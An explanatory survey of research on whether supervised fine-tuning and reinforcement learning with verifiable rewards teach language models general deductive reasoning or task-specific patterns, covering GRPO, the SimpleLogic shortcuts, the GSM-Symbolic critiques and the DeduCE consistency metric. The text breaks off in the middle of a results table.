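# Do supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning teach language models general deductive reasoning or task-specific patterns?

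## What do the two training methods do, and what would count as general deductive reasoning?

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining, to produce a base model. A base model can continue almost any text but is unreliable at solving problems, so developers train it further, mainly using two methods to improve reasoning. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce worked solutions. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it writes its own solutions, and a program rewards the ones that end in the right answer. Both methods raise scores on tests of mathematics and logic, often by a great deal, but researchers disagree about whether the model has become better at deduction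 in general or has learned patterns that work only on problems like those in its training.

### Deduction

A deduction draws a conclusion that must be true if its premises are true. For example, the rule of transitivity lets us conclude "if A then C" (A→C) from "if A then B" (A→B) and "if B then C" (B→C). A deductive problem has premises, inference rules and a target conclusion. Solving it means finding a sequence of rule applications that leads from the premises to the target.

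*DEDUCE*, a Microsoft Research study (Pandey, Dubey et al., 2025), gives an example with seven premises: A→B, B→C, B→D, C→F, D→F, E→F and F→G. The target is A→G. A proof that runs A→C, A→F, A→G is sound. Another that runs A→D, A→E, E→G reaches the same true conclusion, but its second step is false because no premise leads from A to E. A training method that checks only the final answer would reward both proofs equally.

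According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence*, most contemporary accounts take the relation between premises and conclusion to be formal as well as necessary. If Peter is Greg's mother's brother's son, then Peter must be Greg's cousin, but this inference depends on what "cousin" means. Transitivity doesn't depend on the meaning of a word like that. The logician Alfred Tarski proposed that a notion is logical if it stays the same however the objects under discussion are reshuffled, which is true of identity but not of "is the mother of". This definition yields a test for general deductive reasoning. Someone who has grasped transitivity can apply it to birds, contracts and water pumps alike, and a change of topic should add no difficulty beyond the effort of reading.

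Few of the experiments use pure logic. Many use arithmetic word problems, which require arithmetic as well as logical inference, but each step still follows from earlier ones.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Early attempts to make models reason relied on prompting. Users asked for a chain of thought, meaning the steps that a model writes before its answer, and accuracy rose, though unstably. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, describe how developers then moved the habit into the model's parameters by training on written chains of thought. Each training example pairs a question *x* with a target text *y*, which consists of the reasoning followed by the answer. Training minimises the loss

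$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, *D* for the dataset, and π for the probability the model gives to the *t*-th target token, given the question and all earlier target tokens. A target token adds about 0.1 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the probability is 0.01. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the total.

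The loss rewards matching one particular text, token by token, and gives no credit for a valid proof that takes another route. It weights the token that carries the decisive inference the same as the "therefore" before it. Yu and colleagues hold that training on long solutions still "compels the model to internalize intrinsic causal structures". That may happen, but the loss does not guarantee it. A model can lower the loss by representing the rule that produced the next step or by learning that texts of this kind usually continue this way, and the two may be impossible to tell apart on the training data. Their survey also lists severe overfitting and limited generalisation among the known weaknesses of standard SFT.

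Another weakness of supervised fine-tuning is that the model predicts each token from all earlier target tokens, so during training it always continues someone else's correct work. It therefore gets little practice at recovering from the mistakes it makes when it later continues its own output.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, introduced the name RLVR along with an openly documented recipe. They collected about 30,000 prompts whose answers a program could check, half of them school and competition mathematics and half of them instructions with checkable constraints. The model writes a complete solution, known as a rollout, and a verification function *v* returns a fixed positive reward if the answer is correct and zero otherwise. Training then maximises

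$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[v(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty, with strength β, on the distance between the model's output probabilities and those of a reference copy, usually the model before this stage of training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures that distance. The objective contains no reference solution, so it doesn't require the model to reach the answer in a particular way.

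To turn rewards into parameter changes, most of the experiments on this question use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question it samples a group of *G* rollouts, scores them, and computes for each one an advantage, which is its reward relative to the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the model writes eight rollouts for one question and two are correct. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the two correct rollouts and lowers the probability of those in the other six, while a clipping rule removes the incentive to move any token's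 probability very far in one update. If only one rollout were correct, its advantage would be +2.65. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the question contributes no reward signal. The model can therefore learn through RLVR only from questions that it already solves some of the time.

The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the advantages on questions where nearly all rollouts have the same outcome. Some researchers drop the division for that reason, but this gives less weight to hard questions with a rare success, which may be the ones a model can learn the most from.

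Standard GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. So if one of the two correct rollouts contained the false step A→E, training would reinforce that step as strongly as the sound ones. Over many questions this partly corrects itself, because false steps usually lead to wrong answers. But a shortcut that reliably produces right answers on the training problems gets the same reward as sound deduction. Like the SFT loss, the reward alone cannot distinguish the two.

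In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) applied GRPO directly to a base model, without SFT, and rewarded only correct answers and the required format. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million rollouts in total. The model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Its solutions grew longer and began to include checks and changes of approach that nobody had written out for it. DeepSeek-AI also notes that the base model had seen a great deal of mathematics and code in pretraining, so it could already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Researchers disagree about whether such selection adds ability or only makes existing ability more reliable, and they study the question using pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds.

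### Mixed recipes and distillation

Most reasoning models are trained with both methods. Lambert and colleagues trained a Llama 3.1 base model with SFT, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then with RLVR. DeepSeek-AI found R1-Zero hard to read because it mixed Chinese and English within a single solution, so they built its successor, DeepSeek-R1, in alternating stages: SFT on a few thousand conversational solutions, RL, more SFT on a wider dataset, and more RL. Its AIME score was 59.0% after the first SFT stage, well below R1-Zero's, then rose to 74.0% after the first RL stage and 79.8% by the end. Because the final score reflects both methods, it is poor evidence about either one. That evidence has to come from experiments that start from one base model and vary the training.

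Distillation makes the distinction between SFT and RL even less clear. It means fine-tuning a student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher model. In off-policy distillation, the teacher writes the solutions and the student learns to imitate them, so this is SFT on machine-written solutions. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the solutions and the teacher scores each token by the probability it assigns to that token. *On-Policy Distillation*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares RL and the two kinds of distillation to ways of learning chess. RL is like playing games without a coach and being told only who won. Off-policy distillation is like watching a grandmaster, whose positions a beginner will seldom reach. On-policy distillation is like playing your own games while a coach grades every move.

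| Method | Who writes the solutions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, off-policy distillation | People or a teacher model | On every token |
| RLVR | The model itself | Once per solution |
| On-policy distillation | The model itself | On every token, from the teacher |

Many researchers suspect that RL often generalises better than SFT because of who writes the training text (the middle column), since a model that trains on its own text learns to cope with its own mistakes. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) tested this in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning* by distilling larger Llama and Qwen models into smaller ones on medical, scientific and arithmetic problems, changing only whether the student or the teacher wrote the text. In the main Llama experiments, this made almost no difference on problems like those in training: the best average accuracy was 72% with the student's text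 and 73% with the teacher's. Students trained on their own text did better on harder versions of an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, although the advantage did not reliably last through later RLVR. So who writes the text seems to affect generalisation somewhat but hardly changes accuracy on familiar kinds of problems, at least in models of about one billion parameters.

SFT and RLVR differ in more than who writes the training solutions, so a direct comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that difference. RLVR also learns from wrong solutions and gets far less feedback per solution. With eight rollouts per question, it trains on eight times as many solutions as an SFT run with one solution per question.

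### Two hypotheses and how to test them

Pandey and colleagues take the sceptical position that SFT and RL enhance "task-specific patterns rather than general deductive reasoning", even when the underlying reasoning task stays the same. They base this partly on deductive consistency, a measure of whether a model gets later steps right when given the first few. The rival hypothesis is that training on deductive problems teaches general deductive reasoning.

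To tell the two apart, researchers compare results on in-distribution tests, which use problems from the same source as the training problems, with results on out-of-distribution tests, which use problems that differ from the training problems in some stated way. For example, a training problem might read, "If the valve is open, the pump runs. If the pump runs, the tank gains 3 litres a minute. The valve is open for 4 minutes. How much water does the tank gain?" The answer is 12 litres. Researchers can alter this problem in at least five ways without changing the rules needed to solve it.

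| Change | Altered problem | What could fail if the model learned a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 17 litres a minute, for 23 minutes | Recall of a familiar answer |
| Depth | Six more conditions lie between valve and pump | A template with a fixed number of steps |
| Wording | "The pump runs whenever the valve is open" | Reliance on the cue words "if" and "then" |
| Logical form | "If the pump is not running, the valve is not open" | A habit of reading conditions from left to right |
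| Subject | Clauses in a loan contract trigger one another and then a monthly fee | Associations with pumps and tanks |

The gain in accuracy from before to after training should shrink as the test problems become less like the training problems if training taught task-specific patterns, but it should persist if training taught general deductive reasoning. The gain matters here rather than the final score because a strong base model may do well on the altered problems without the later training.

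A model's scores can rise on tasks it wasn't trained on for reasons other than better deduction. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, used RL to train the base model Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics alone. Its average on mathematics tests rose from 42.7 to 50.9, and its average on twelve tests of other kinds of reasoning rose by more, from 33.8 to 43.8. But one of the largest rises was on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, where the base model had scored 9.2, about what it would get by guessing. Some of that improvement probably came from learning to finish an answer in a form the scoring program could read, which is useful but isn't deduction.

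Errors accumulate as problems get deeper, so a reasoner that understands the rules but gets each step right 98% of the time will solve a ten-step problem only 82% of the time. Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) report figures in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* that can be used to account for this. They trained small models with GRPO on artificial word problems of one to five steps, where each step uses the previous step's result, and tested them on problems of up to 18 steps.

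| Model | Training | 5 steps | 6 steps | 10 steps | 11–18 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Before | 39% | 16% | 5% | 3% |
| | After | 90% | 87% | 60% | 27% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Before | 75% | 70% | 62% | 44% |
| | After | 98% | 98% | 94% | 87% |

The smaller model gained 51 points at five steps and 55 at ten, which is twice the greatest depth it was trained on. Memorised five-step templates would be unlikely to produce the gain at ten steps. But if the model's errors were independent from step to step, its accuracy at ten steps should be about the square of its accuracy at five, or 81%. It was 60%, so something besides accumulated errors goes wrong as problems get longer. The same calculation for the larger model predicts 96%, close to the measured 94%, so accumulated errors almost fully account for its accuracy at ten steps. Mordig and colleagues interpret the gap between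 shallow and deep problems as a sign that models struggle to learn the underlying rules, but the larger model's results don't require so strong a conclusion.

The two hypotheses are best treated as the ends of a scale, and a model's position on it can depend on how the test problems differ from the training problems. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed this in *OMEGA* by using GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an already fine-tuned model, on about a thousand easy problems at a time. On Zebra puzzles, where the solver works out who lives where from a list of clues, accuracy rose by 61 points at the trained difficulty and by 53 at a higher one. In geometry, it rose by 31 and 8 points. When a test problem required two skills that the model had practised separately, little of the gain carried over. When it required an unfamiliar strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings, and in one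 setting, on matrix rank, training lowered accuracy on these problems.

How well the gains from RLVR carry over to new problems also depends on the kind of inference. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026), a controlled study, tested RLVR on four kinds of logical task. For deduction, induction and analogy, the gains outside the range of the training data were about 50–70% of those inside it. For abduction, which is inference from an observation to its most likely explanation, performance outside that range got worse. The partial transfer in the first three is what we would expect if the model had learned something general along with a good deal that was task-specific.

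The question matters in practice because nobody can test a model on every problem it will meet. Suppose a firm wants to know whether forty interlocking contract clauses permit a certain payment, and its model scores 95% on a logic benchmark. If the model reasons deductively, that score is good evidence that it can handle the contract, because valid forms of argument hold for any subject and the remaining risk is that the model misreads a clause or makes a slip. If it matches patterns, the score measures only how well it does on problems that resemble the benchmark, and the firm would need to check separately that it stays accurate with longer chains of reasoning, legal wording and conditions in an unusual form. RLVR adds to the difficulty because it can train only on problems whose answers a program can check, while people most want help with problems that have no such check. Those problems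 differ from the training problems in at least that respect, and wrong answers to them are the least likely to be noticed.

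## How can a model score well on reasoning problems without reasoning?

A model can get a problem right without deducing anything by relying on a feature of the problem that usually goes with the right answer. This is called taking a shortcut. Suppose most of the long questions in a set of logic exercises have the answer "true". A model that answers "true" whenever a question is long will score well on that set, but it will fail on long questions whose answer is "false".

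Training favours shortcuts because a feature that correlates with the answer lowers the loss almost at once, while a six-step deduction may not help until the model can carry out all six steps. Once the shortcut gets most answers right, the model can learn a better method only from the few problems where the shortcut fails.

### A logic task that a model mastered and then failed

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, showed that a model can score well without reasoning. They used BERT, an early language model, and an artificial task called SimpleLogic. Each problem gives facts ("Alice is smart"), rules ("if smart and cautious, then sad") and a query ("Alice is sad"), and the model must answer whether the query follows. The adjectives are arbitrary labels, so world knowledge doesn't help. A problem has 5 to 30 adjectives, up to four times as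 many rules, and a depth (the number of successive inferences required) of at most six.

Forward chaining solves every such problem. It applies each rule whose conditions hold, adds the rule's conclusion to the facts, and repeats until nothing new appears. Zhang and colleagues proved that BERT can represent this procedure. They set its parameters by hand so that each layer after the first performed one round, and this version solved every problem up to depth ten. So if a trained BERT fails on these problems, the cause is what it learned, not its size.

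The training problems came from two methods. The rule-priority method draws facts, rules and a query at random, then runs forward chaining to find the answer. The label-priority method first assigns true or false to each adjective at random, then draws facts and rules that agree with those labels. Either method can produce any problem in SimpleLogic, so they differ only in how often each kind of problem appears. Each method's set had 560,000 problems.

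| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 1 | Depth 3 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.8% | 99.3% | 95.5% |
| | Label-priority | 99.8% | 96.0% | 57.3% |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| | Rule-priority | 66.9% | 54.2% | 69.2% |
| Both | Both | 99.9% | 99.4% | 95.6% |
| | Label-priority with more alternative proofs | 97.2% | 80.3% | 55.2% |

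Training on both sets didn't fix the problem. A small change to the label-priority method brought accuracy at depth six back down to 55%, where random guessing would score 50%.

One shortcut was to count the rules. Adding a rule can create a new proof but can't invalidate an old one, so the more rules a problem has, the more likely a random query is to follow from them. In the rule-priority set, the answer was "true" for 49.9% of problems with 38 rules and for 92.7% of those with 80. A model that only counted rules could give "true" a probability of 0.93 on the 80-rule problems, for an average loss of about 0.26, compared with 0.69 if it gave both answers equal probability. The relation between rule count and answer is different in the label-priority set, so a model that learned to use rule count on one set would be misled on the other.

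To check whether BERT used the number of rules, Zhang and colleagues built a balanced set in which half the problems were true at every rule count up to 80. The original model's accuracy at depth six was 88.3% on this set, down from 95.5%. A model trained on the balanced set scored 68.1% on label-priority problems of that depth, up from 57.3%. So the rule count explains part of the failure, and other features presumably explain much of the rest. The number of facts also predicts the answer. So does the average length of the rules, because a rule with three conditions seldom applies.

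Balancing several features at once soon becomes impractical. Suppose a share *p* of the problems with a given combination of features are true, where *p* is above one half. To keep equal numbers of true and false problems, you have to generate 1/(2(1 − *p*)) times as many as you keep. Among problems with 15 facts, *p* is 0.908 and the factor is about 5.5. Fixing the average rule length as well raises *p* to 0.975 and the factor to 20. Fixing the number of rules too raises *p* to 0.991 and the factor to about 56.

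Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT had not learned to reason. The evidence for this is strong for the model trained on label-priority problems, which got only 67% of one-step rule-priority problems right. But the model trained on rule-priority problems scored 96% on unfamiliar problems of depth three, so it had learned something that worked for short proofs. BERT also could not write down intermediate conclusions before answering, whereas current reasoning models do.

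Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, found an easier way to remove shortcuts. They trained small networks from scratch on rule-priority problems and paired many of the problems with a nearly identical one that had the opposite answer. For example, they deleted a rule that the proof needed and added a useless rule with the same conclusion. Both versions then have the same number of rules, so a model can't tell them apart by counting. In the combined data, the correlation between rule count and answer fell from 0.277 to 0.019.

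The twins raised accuracy on label-priority problems by about 7 points at the depths used in training, but only for models that also learned to write out forward chaining step by step. Models without that extra training, which answered directly, showed no measurable gain at those depths. Vompa and Tammet suggest that a model whose progress depended entirely on shortcuts has nothing left to learn from once they are gone. In much deeper networks, with up to 128 layers, direct answers became as accurate as chains of thought at the trained depths, though chains of thought still did better on longer proofs. These are toy models without pretraining, so the experiment shows what such networks can learn under good conditions but doesn't show what SFT or RLVR usually teaches a large model.

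### Memorised benchmarks

SimpleLogic has only two possible answers, so even a weak statistical clue helps a lot. Such a clue helps much less when the answer could be any number. The main concern then is that the model may be remembering answers. Benchmarks are public and developers pretrain on web text, so a model may have already seen the test questions and their solutions, which is called benchmark contamination.

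*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested for contamination by cutting questions short and having models continue them. Given the first 60% of each question in MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B accurately reconstructed the rest for more than half of the questions. Given 80%, it reached the right answer 63.8% of the time. The reconstructions are stronger evidence of contamination than the answers, because a model can hardly deduce the wording of a missing ending, but 80% of a question may be enough to solve it. Contamination matters here because many training experiments use Qwen2.5 models. If a base model has partly memorised a benchmark, RLVR could raise its score just by making recall more reliable.

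### Benchmarks with changed numbers

One remedy is to change the numbers in a problem but keep the method of solution, so that a memorised answer is useless. Srivastava and colleagues (2024) did this for MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems, in *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap*. They rewrote 2,060 of the problems as short programs that generate a new question and its answer from random inputs, then used the programs to make three new versions of the benchmark. A model got credit for a problem only if it solved the original and all three new versions. By that standard, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 25.98% to 10.82%, a relative loss of 58%, which they call its reasoning gap. Other models had gaps of up to 80%. Srivastava and colleagues interpret a gap of zero as true reasoning and a gap of 100% as pure memorisation. They didn't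 prompt the models to reason step by step, and they expected better prompting to narrow the gap.

The best-known test of this kind is Apple's *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). It turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, into templates whose names and numbers could be changed, then tested 25 models, all from 2024 or earlier, on 50 versions of each question. It also included harder versions with one or two extra clauses, and a set called GSM-NoOp in which each problem contains a clause meant to be irrelevant.

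| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | One clause added | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 23.3% | 8.9% | 11.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 64.8% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 68.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

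Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesise that models "attempt to replicate the reasoning steps observed in their training data" rather than reason logically. When they fine-tuned Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems with one added clause, its accuracy rose slightly on new problems of that kind but fell on problems with two added clauses. We'd expect this if SFT had taught a task-specific pattern, although it is a single result from a small model.

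### Does a lower score mean the model had memorised the answers?

A drop in accuracy shows memorisation only if the changed problems are as hard as the originals, and often they were harder. One published GSM-Symbolic template comes from a question about 62 toys, 14 of them bouncy balls. The template allows only 100 to 500 toys and 85 to 200 bouncy balls, so it can't produce the original question. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a statistical critique of the study, estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in that problem right 86.6% of the time with numbers close to the original ones, and 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers. That difference of 4.5 points is equal to most of the 5.9 points that the model lost on the whole benchmark. For Llama-3-8B, which is better at addition, the difference was under one point.

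Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that arithmetic errors can't explain much of the drop. They checked the calculations that Gemma2-9b-it wrote out and found 98.9% correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. But if a solution takes four calculations and errors are independent, the model would get all four right 95.7% of the time on GSM8K and 93.4% on GSM-Symbolic. Under those assumptions, arithmetic errors would explain about 2 of the 8 points that Gemma2-9b-it lost.

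Chance is another explanation. A model that gets 88% of such questions right in the long run could score from 82% to 94% on a particular set of 100. The critique found a significant drop in 3 of the 25 models and a significant rise in one when it tested each separately, and only weak evidence of a decline across all of them together. A drop that isn't significant may still be real. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models, which let them account for the difficulty of each question, and found significant changes in eight.

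They also confirmed that the new problems contain larger numbers overall. Controlling for this made the change insignificant in four of the eight models. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote a short program to do the arithmetic, so it had probably understood the problems but miscalculated. For Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except patterns learned in training. Some kind of memorisation remains plausible for a few of these models, but the benchmark doesn't establish it for all of them.

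Mirzadeh and colleagues reject the premise of the statistical objection. They argue that someone who understands a grade-school question should get it right every time, so any variation between versions counts against the model. Their best evidence is that Gemma2-9b sometimes solved a question but failed it when only the names were changed, which leaves the arithmetic the same. This shows that the model was unreliable. But a model that deduces and sometimes makes mistakes would also vary, so we can't tell from this result whether the model was deducing badly or matching patterns.

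Random values can also turn a sensible problem into nonsense. In one MATH problem, a spinner has "four equal sections" labelled 2, 3, 4 and 5, and another has five sections with single-digit labels. The solver must find the probability that the product of two spins is a two-digit even number. Srivastava and colleagues wrote a program to generate variants of this problem. It can put five-digit numbers on the spinners, ask about ten-digit products, and give the first spinner up to nine labels while still describing it as having four sections. GPT-4 solved the original and answered "no solution" to all three variants. Srivastava and colleagues took this as a sign that its original answer had been spurious, but "no solution" is a reasonable answer when a spinner has four sections and nine labels.

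Their scoring rule, which requires a model to get four versions right in a row, can also inflate the gap, but it had less effect in practice than one might expect. A model that solved each version 80% of the time, independently, would get credit for only 41% of problems and show a gap of 49% without having memorised anything. The measured gap, however, was already close to its final size with a single new version, so the models mostly failed the same problems each time. The gap doesn't show whether they failed because they lacked understanding or because those variants were harder.

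### How current models do

Strong models now do as well on grade-school problems with changed numbers as on the originals. The gap had nearly closed by 2024, when GPT-4o scored a tenth of a point lower on the new versions and the reasoning model o1-mini scored higher on them (94.5%) than on the originals (93.0%). *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applied seven kinds of change, each at several strengths, to the same 100 problems. The stronger models largely maintained their accuracy when the format or meaning changed, and only the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, collapsed when the problems contained distracting material.

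Flawed questions partly explain the large drops on GSM-NoOp. In the best-known example, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and "five of them were a bit smaller than average". The intended total is 190, but models answered 185, as a person might if they assumed the remark was there for a reason. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the test on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude wrote new clauses that were meant to be irrelevant, because Apple had not released its own. At first, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then classified only 117 of the 945 clauses as truly irrelevant, and on those problems accuracy fell by zero to two points, too little to distinguish from chance. When a second model did the sorting, it kept three times as many clauses, and the drop was still indistinguishable from zero. A sample of 117 can't rule out a small remaining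 effect, but the results are hard to reconcile with a general inability to ignore irrelevant facts.

The evidence from competition mathematics is less clear. *Putnam-AXIOM* (2025) varied the constants and variable names in 100 problems from the Putnam, a university competition, and reported a sharp fall in accuracy, which it attributed to memorisation. That result covers the models of 2025, and the objections about arithmetic and badly formed variants would need to be checked here too. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) changed how AIME problems were presented, rather than their numbers, and still found that two open models and Claude Opus 4.6 each lost about half their accuracy, though other closed models mostly kept theirs.

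Changing the numbers in a problem can expose a memorised answer, but a model could still score perfectly by using a memorised method. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) therefore distinguishes simple perturbations, which the same method can still solve, from hard ones, which keep most of the wording but require a different and more difficult solution. In the earlier example of the pump that fills a tank, a model that has learned to multiply the two numbers will be right whatever they are. It will be wrong if the flow increases by a litre every minute, whereas a model that works from the premises would not rely on multiplication alone.

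## How does the deductive consistency measure work?

Pandey and colleagues designed deductive consistency to find where a model goes wrong on a changed problem, which a wrong final answer doesn't show. Their framework, DeduCE, gives a model the first few correct steps of a solution, lets it write the rest, and checks the later steps. They hoped to measure separately how well a model understands a set of premises and how well it draws a chain of conclusions from them. They found that accuracy fell as the chains got longer but hardly changed with the number of premises. In a workshop version of the study, they called this fall a "fundamental limitation" of language models.

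### Scoring a proof step by step

The faulty proof of A→G described earlier (A→D, A→E, E→G) has two true steps and one false one, so it scores 2/3.

To test how a model handles more premises, Pandey and colleagues take a correct proof, such as A→C, A→F, A→G, and add its first *k* steps to the premises. With *k* = 1, the model is given A→C and could still wrongly write A→E next. With *k* = 2, it is also given A→F and only has to derive A→G.

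The model is now more likely to finish correctly, but this may be only because it has fewer steps left. Suppose a model gets each step right 90% of the time, whatever it starts with. It would complete a five-step proof without error 59% of the time from the beginning, 81% of the time with three steps already done, and 90% of the time with four done. So its score would rise even though it was no better at using premises.

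Pandey and colleagues correct for this by also counting hops, the number of steps from the last one given to the one they check. With *M* problems, deductive consistency at *k* given steps and *l* hops is

$$\text{DedCons}(k,l) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{the model gets step } k+l \text{ of problem } j \text{ right}\big]$$

The symbol 𝟙 equals one when the condition in brackets holds and zero otherwise. (The paper's formula uses step *k* + *l* + 1 because it numbers hops from zero, while the paper's tables number them from one, as here.) DedCons(3, 1) and DedCons(1, 3) both concern the fourth step of a solution. For DedCons(3, 1) the model has to take only that step, while for DedCons(1, 3) it must first work out the second and third steps itself. Varying *k* with *l* fixed shows the effect of extra premises, and varying *l* with *k* fixed shows the effect of a longer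 chain.

In pure logic, a program can check any step against the premises. For a word problem, Pandey and colleagues have only one reference solution, so they check whether the model's solution contains the same intermediate results. This can penalise valid reasoning. For example, the proof A→D, A→F, A→G is sound but would lose credit for lacking the reference step A→C.

They therefore also report coverage, which they define in words as the share of the reference solution's variables that the model also works out. If V<sub>S</sub> is the set of variables in the reference solution and V<sub>A</sub> the set in the model's solution, this is

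$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{\sum_j |V_{S,j} \cap V_{A,j}|}{\sum_j |V_{S,j}|}$$

The formula printed in the paper has V<sub>A</sub> in the denominator instead. If a model finds all three reference results and two others, its coverage is 100% by the verbal definition and 60% by the printed formula. If it finds only one of the three and nothing else, the figures are 33% and 100%. The reported values probably follow the verbal definition, because the pipeline looks only for variables that are in the reference solution, and the printed formula would then always give 100%. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, reported coverage was 96.7% to 98.9% when the given steps kept their original wording, so alternative routes to the answer can explain only a small part of the errors there.

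A later benchmark, *ConsensusBench* (2026), also scores intermediate results. It has 5,577 problems, with an average of 6.8 annotated intermediate results each, and measures the share of those results that appear in a model's solution. Unlike deductive consistency, this score covers the whole solution, so it doesn't separate the effect of extra premises from the effect of a longer chain.

Pandey and colleagues sum up each model with two numbers. One is first-hop consistency, which they call "base". The other is decay, which is the slope of the straight line that best fits consistency against hops, with its sign reversed:

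$$\text{Decay} = -\frac{\sum_l (x_l - \bar{x})(D_l - \bar{D})}{\sum_l (x_l - \bar{x})^2}, \qquad x_l = \frac{l}{l_{\max}}$$

Here *D<sub>l</sub>* is the consistency at *l* hops, averaged over the numbers of given steps, and the bars mark means over all hops. A perfect reasoner has a first-hop consistency of one and a decay of zero. On GSM8K, Llama-3.3-70B lost an average of 4.2 points per hop over five hops, which becomes the reported decay of 0.212 when the hop numbers are divided by five. The decays reported for the study's synthetic problems are about the size of the loss per hop, without this scaling, so a decay of 0.02 there doesn't mean that a model lost consistency ten times more slowly than one with a decay of 0.2 on GSM8K.

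### From a school problem to a test

DeduCE needs new problems with known intermediate results. To get them, Pandey and colleagues begin with a model's solution to a GSM8K problem. In one example, Yasna has a 60-page book and a 12-page book and wants to finish both in 6 weeks. The solution adds 60 and 12 to get 72 pages, multiplies 6 by 7 to get 42 days, and would end by dividing 72 by 42 to get about 1.7 pages a day.

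A second model, Llama-3-70B, replaces the numbers in the question and the solution with named placeholders. It then writes a Python program that computes each placeholder from the numbers in the question. The pipeline runs this program with the original numbers and keeps the problem only if every value matches the written solution and the final answer matches the benchmark's. Pandey and colleagues sampled 1,000 problems and kept the 165 that passed these checks for every model they compared.

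For each of the 165, they drew ten sets of new numbers and ran the program on each set to get the new intermediate results. They then filled in the template to produce a new question and its correct solution. They put the question in the user's message and the first *k* steps at the start of the model's reply, so that the model continued as though it had written those steps itself. Finally, they used Llama-3-70B to extract the value of each variable from the finished solution and compared these values with the program's.

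The pipeline counts a result's hops by its position in the written solution, which can differ from the number of inferences the result needs. For example, Yasna's 42 days come second in the solution but follow directly from the question, so a model that got the 72 pages wrong could still get the 42 days right.

The study's synthetic set, SynDeduct, has longer chains and needs no second model to write a reference solution. Its sample question lists 60 quantities with arbitrary names. Three have given values (Masako is 8, Nalca is 2 and Gassman is 5), and each of the other 57 is the sum or difference of two earlier ones. The question asks for the value of Arvelo, which is −32. Finding it takes only six of the 57 calculations, so the model has to pick out the relevant statements. The full set has ten questions for every combination of one to twelve given steps and one to twelve hops, for a total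 of 1,440. A final answer counts as correct if it is within 5% of the true value.

### Does the decay show a limit on reasoning?

Pandey and colleagues tested six instruction-tuned models from 2024. The table shows the models' consistency on the changed GSM8K problems. The last column shows first-hop consistency raised to the fifth power, which is the score we would expect at five hops if each step depended on the one before and errors were independent.

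| Model | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops | 5 hops | Expected at 5 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-Math-72B | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
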